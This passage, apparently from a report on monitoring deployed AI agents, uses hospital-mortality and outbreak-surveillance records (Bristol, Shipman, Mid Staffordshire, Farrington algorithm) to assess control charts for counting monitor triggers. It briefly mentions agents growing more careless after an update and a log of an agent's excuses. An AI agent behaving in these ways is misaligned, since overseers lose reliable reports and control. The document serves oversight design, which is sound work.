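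Providers may change or retire a model without warning. Facchini found that they promise between zero and six months' notice, and that they failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked.

### Why published totals cannot test a chart

OpenAI's 1,000 alerts could have arrived at a steady 200 a month for five months, or risen from 100 in the first month to 150, 200, 250 and 300. A chart should raise no alarm in the first case but should raise one in the second, unless the amount of work also tripled. The total alone is therefore not enough to test whether a chart works.

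Meta's average of 29.2% over five weeks has the same limitation, because it is compatible with either a constant rate or a rise from 25% to 33%. With about 8,600 trajectories a week, such a rise would be more than ten standard errors, so the five weekly figures would distinguish the two cases. Nanda and colleagues say they analysed the data by week, but they published only the average. They also warn that other experiments running at the company could have affected the rates.

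To test a chart on real records, researchers would need four things for each day:

- the number of monitored tasks or actions, by type
- the number of triggers of each kind, and the number of sessions they came from
- the versions of the agent, the monitor and the policy
- the result of any investigation, including reviews of tasks that the monitor did not flag

The investigations are the only way to tell a correct alarm from a false one. A company can do all of this without publishing its users' conversations, although the counts could reveal how much business it does.

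Five months of records from one company would still not be enough to check a chart's false-alarm rate. Researchers would need several years of records, or records covering shorter periods from many deployments.

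## Hospital and disease surveillance records of the same charts

Health services have long records of deaths, infections and complications. The counts are noisy, and the patients change from year to year. Statisticians have applied CUSUMs and similar charts to many of these counts, and investigators have followed up some of the resulting alarms, so it is possible to see what usually caused the alarms.

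### Deaths after heart surgery at Bristol

In the 1980s and 1990s, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and a public inquiry followed. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used records of patients under one year old from 1984 to 1995 to work out when a chart would have raised an alarm. Their test adds up the same scores as the risk-adjusted CUSUM but does not reset to zero. With reasonable limits, it could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, several years before the records end.

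The register matters because it supplied results from other hospitals for comparison. If a surgical unit's death rate is high from the start, a baseline taken from its own past includes the problem, and a chart designed to detect change may never signal.

A retrospective test makes a chart look good because the researchers chose a hospital they already knew was in trouble. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also tested a team of adult heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation. In a broader check, *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the same kind of test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts and raised alerts in 6 of 83 hospital-years, while the state's public reports identified 5.

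### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 of his patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues ran their test on deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. The same test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, date even the earlier alarm to the end of 1985, when Shipman had already killed more than 60 people. They add that it was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual doctors.

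The public inquiry into the murders wanted to know how many innocent doctors such a system would flag. Its pilot study, *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003), ran CUSUM charts on yearly deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after adjustment for age, so the researchers allowed for extra variation from unmeasured differences between patients. Charts tuned to a rise of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, and charts tuned to a rise of four flagged 12. Shipman was in both groups. According to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examines later events at a hospital in Chester, this analysis would have flagged him about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

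Investigators looked into the 11 other doctors who crossed the stricter limit. Spiegelhalter and Best report that a large share of their patients' deaths had occurred in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. Five of the 11 worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year in which each of these five doctors' charts had signalled. Death rates among their patients were 1.45 to 2.39 times the county average after adjustment for age and sex. About 37% of the deaths occurred in nursing homes and private hospitals, compared with 22% across the county, and the doctors with the highest death rates also had the largest shares of nursing-home deaths.

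Two experienced doctors then read the notes of 153 patients who had died. They found no evidence of poor care, but in 39 cases neither would have signed the death certificate based on the notes. Billett and colleagues attribute this to missing information rather than suspicious deaths. They describe the investigation as slow and costly. They also acknowledge a weakness in their explanation, since care in nursing homes can be poor and a high death rate there could still indicate a problem.

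These alarms reflected death rates that really were high. One of the five doctors had 50 deaths in a year when the county's rates predicted about 21. Aylin and colleagues had calculated a 97% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate for the setting that flagged 33 doctors, but those figures only cover whether a death rate is high, and the usual reason for a high rate was the kind of patients the doctor had. The ARL0 likewise puts no limit on alarms from real changes with harmless causes.

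### Alarms across the English health service

England introduced national monitoring in 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes Imperial College London's system of monthly CUSUM alerts for 122 diagnoses and procedures. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a second system, used by the health regulator. It covered 160 hospital trusts and about 1,200 patient groups, which could have required nearly 200,000 charts, although the regulator combined some of the smaller groups. This second system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

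The regulator chose a threshold that in its experience kept the proportion of chance alerts below 10%. It then checked each alert for recording errors and for differences between patients that the risk adjustment had missed. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, it pursued 42 with the hospital. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to a plan for improvement. These figures cover different periods and include alerts from Imperial's system, but they suggest that far more alerts had an ordinary explanation than the 10% limit on chance alerts would imply.

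The most serious case shows the opposite danger, that a real problem is dismissed as a recording error. From mid-2007, both systems repeatedly signalled high death rates at Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital. The trust blamed the way it coded its patients' conditions, which was plausible because coding errors did cause other alerts. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality, especially among emergency admissions, and many organisational failures. A company that attributes each rise in triggers to a change in its monitor could make the same mistake, unless it tests that explanation by running the old and new monitors on the same transcripts.

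### Two trials in surgery

Detecting a problem helps patients only if someone fixes it. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) tested both steps in 40 French surgical departments. They randomly assigned 20 departments to use control charts and 20 to continue as usual, then compared outcomes in 2014–15 with those in 2017–18. The analysis included 155,362 adults who had digestive tract surgery.

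Every quarter, the departments in the first group received Shewhart charts of deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications. A chart signalled if one point lay more than three standard deviations from the department's average, or if two of three successive points lay more than two standard deviations from it. Each department also chose two staff members to lead the programme. They attended three days of training, displayed the charts in operating rooms, held team meetings and kept a log of changes to care.

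| Outcome within 30 days | With charts, before → after | Without charts, before → after | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major adverse event | 10.9% → 11.1% | 11.0% → 12.0% | 0.89 (0.83–0.96) |
| Death | 1.6% → 1.4% | 1.6% → 1.7% | 0.84 (0.71–0.99) |
| Intensive care stay | 5.7% → 5.6% | 5.6% → 5.9% | 0.85 (0.76–0.94) |
| Repeat operation | 4.2% → 4.5% | 4.4% → 5.0% | 0.91 (0.82–1.00) |
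| Severe complication | 3.9% → 4.3% | 4.1% → 4.7% | 0.96 (0.87–1.07) |

The last column gives the change in the odds of each outcome in departments with charts, divided by the change in departments without them, after adjustment for differences between patients. For major adverse events, the main outcome, the absolute difference was 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event prevented for every 114 patients (70 to 280). The raw rate rose less in the departments with charts than in the others, but it did not fall, so a study without a control group would have shown no benefit.

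The trial tested charts together with meetings, training and a plan for responding, so it can't separate their effects. The charts produced a median of only three signals per hospital in two years. If each hospital had a chart for each of the four outcomes and seven types of operation, chance alone would produce one or two signals. The teams recorded an average of 20 changes to their care, so many of those changes were probably not responses to a signal. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that the attention to quality, rather than the charts, could have improved the results. Changes in how hospitals recorded complications could also have affected the results, although deaths, intensive care stays and repeat operations are harder to miscount because hospitals bill for them.

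The nine departments that followed the programme most closely had a larger reduction in major adverse events (a ratio of 0.84, compared with 0.93 in the other 11). However, this comparison was not randomised, and well-run departments may be better both at following a programme and at improving their surgery.

*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) reports an American trial that measured detection more directly. The trial added weekly control charts to the usual monitoring of infections at 29 hospitals, in stages and in random order. The charts led to 74 formal investigations and the usual methods to 24, even though the charts covered fewer operations. The chart investigations also found more infections after operations where staff had neglected several recommended precautions. But infections did not become less common.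 The rate with charts was 1.10 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.94 to 1.30), which is compatible with a reduction of at most about 6%.

Better detection therefore didn't lead to better results here. A company may find it easier to respond to a detected problem, because it can restore the previous version of an agent for all its users at once, while a hospital has to change the habits of many people. Restoring the previous version only helps if the new one caused the problem, and is only possible if the old one is still available.

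### The Farrington algorithm and past outbreaks

Since the early 1990s, public health officials in England and Wales have scanned laboratory reports every week for signs of outbreaks. They do this with a method that the statistician Paddy Farrington and three colleagues published in 1996. It covers more than 3,300 types of organism and serves as a backup to epidemiologists, who find many outbreaks themselves. For each organism, the original version works as follows:

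1. It takes the counts from the same seven weeks of the year in each of the past five years, 35 weeks in all, so that winter weeks are compared with winter weeks.
2. It calculates the expected count for the current week, allowing for variation above the Poisson level and for a trend if the data show one.
3. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts and repeats the calculation, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the baseline.
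4. It flags the organism if the current count exceeds a limit that ordinary counts should pass in about 0.5% of weeks.

Because it tests each week separately, the algorithm is closer to a Shewhart chart with a seasonal baseline than to a CUSUM.

The third step gives past outbreaks less weight in the baseline. If last winter's outbreak stays in at full weight, an equally large one this winter can look normal. But Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) found that this correction can go too far when they reviewed the method in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*. It reduced the weight of any week more than one standard deviation above expectation. About one ordinary week in six is that high by chance, so the baseline became too low. The low baseline and the small number of baseline weeks together caused too many false alarms.

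The same effect appears in the running example if the company goes further and discards every baseline day more than one standard deviation above the mean, in case something was wrong that day. The estimated baseline falls from 50 triggers a day to about 48. A CUSUM tuned to detect a 10% rise would then give a false alarm about every eight weeks instead of once a year.

Noufaily and colleagues raised the cutoff for reducing a week's weight, used all the weeks of the past five years with a seasonal adjustment, and always included a trend. In their full paper (2013), they ran the old and new systems side by side on real data, and the new one raised far fewer alarms. That comparison could not show which alarms were correct, since nobody knew exactly when outbreaks had occurred.

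Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, created realistic test data with outbreaks at known dates. They separated about twenty years of real counts into a baseline and a series of outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by one year and added them back. This kept the seasonal patterns and irregularities of the real data. They tested the original algorithm and two revised forms on 959 diseases.

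| | Original | Revised (quasi-Poisson) | Revised (negative binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per week | 1.63% | 0.87% | 0.76% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Average delay for outbreaks of 11 weeks or more | 1.3 weeks | Over 2.4 weeks | Over 2.4 weeks |

Across all 959 diseases, the revision reduces false flags from about 16 a week to seven or eight, but the rate is still above the 0.5% that designers usually aim for when they set the limit. The revision is also less likely to catch short outbreaks and detects the longest ones a week later. This trade-off is reasonable if each flag takes staff time, and Enki and colleagues judged both revised forms better overall.

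The evaluation provides little evidence about slow drift. The researchers treated any smooth long-term trend in the counts as part of the baseline, so only fairly sudden excesses counted as outbreaks. The algorithms also fit a trend to past data, so a slow rise that lasts long enough becomes part of the expected count. Public health officials can accept this because they are looking for outbreaks, but a company that used the same method to monitor AI agents would remove much of the gradual change it wanted to find.

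### When laboratories change their tests

A disease can seem to appear or disappear because laboratories change what they test for. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, found large variations in reports of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, including long runs of zeros, which they attribute to differences in diagnostic practice. They considered such extreme breaks unusual. The number of types of organism reported each week rose strongly over the twenty years, although the number of reporting laboratories tended to fall. This suggests that laboratories had changed their procedures and could identify organisms they would previously have missed.

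The researchers could not tell whether a zero meant that laboratories had looked for an organism and found none or that nobody had looked, so they treated all zeros before an organism's first appearance as missing data. The early zeros in the log of Claude Code's excuses from March 2026 had the same ambiguity.

Reporting habits caused smaller distortions. Some laboratories sent results in batches, which made the weekly counts jump when the number of infections had not changed. For many organisms, counts by date of report varied more than counts by date of specimen collection. A company that reviews its agents' transcripts in batches should likewise date each trigger by when the agent acted, not by when the monitor processed it.

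### How far the comparison with agents holds

Changes in the mix of tasks, imperfect monitors and large numbers of charts cause the same problems for agents as in medicine, but a busy deployment has far more data. The five West Sussex doctors each had between 41 and 59 deaths among their patients in the year examined, while the agents in the running example produce that many triggers in a day. Random variation is therefore a smaller problem for the company, and differences in the work probably account for a larger share of its alarms.

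The company can also know more about those differences. The pilot could not adjust for who lived in a care home because the doctors' patient register did not record this reliably, but an agent's logs normally record the comparable details of each task.

A company may run thousands of identical copies of one model, so if a new version makes them all more careless, none will stand out. Comparison with others, the method that helped at Bristol, then fails unless some sessions still use the old version. However, identical copies make it easier to find changes in workload. If triggers rise for one customer but stay level for everyone else on the same version, the cause is probably that customer's tasks, tools or stored memory rather than the model. Comparing two doctors never allows such a clear inference, because both the doctors and their patients differ.

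A company can also replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a hospital replaces its staff a few at a time. If the company records the date, comparing the weeks before and after is simpler and more powerful than using a chart to look for a change at an unknown date. Charts are more useful for changes that nobody recorded, such as a provider's unannounced update or the slow growth of an agent's memory.

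Hospitals and AI companies differ most in how they can investigate an alarm. A hospital cannot repeat an operation on the same patient with last year's surgical team, and the reviewers in West Sussex had to work from incomplete notes. A company can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same task in a sandbox, hundreds of times if necessary, and read everything they did. An investigation that would take a hospital months may therefore take the company days.

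The medical data are better in one respect, because a death is a definite event, whereas a trigger is only a monitor's judgement, and most triggers in the running example are mistaken. Even Shipman did not hide how many of his patients had died. Spiegelhalter and Best note that a purely statistical estimate of the excess deaths among his older patients almost exactly matched the number of victims the inquiry later confirmed.
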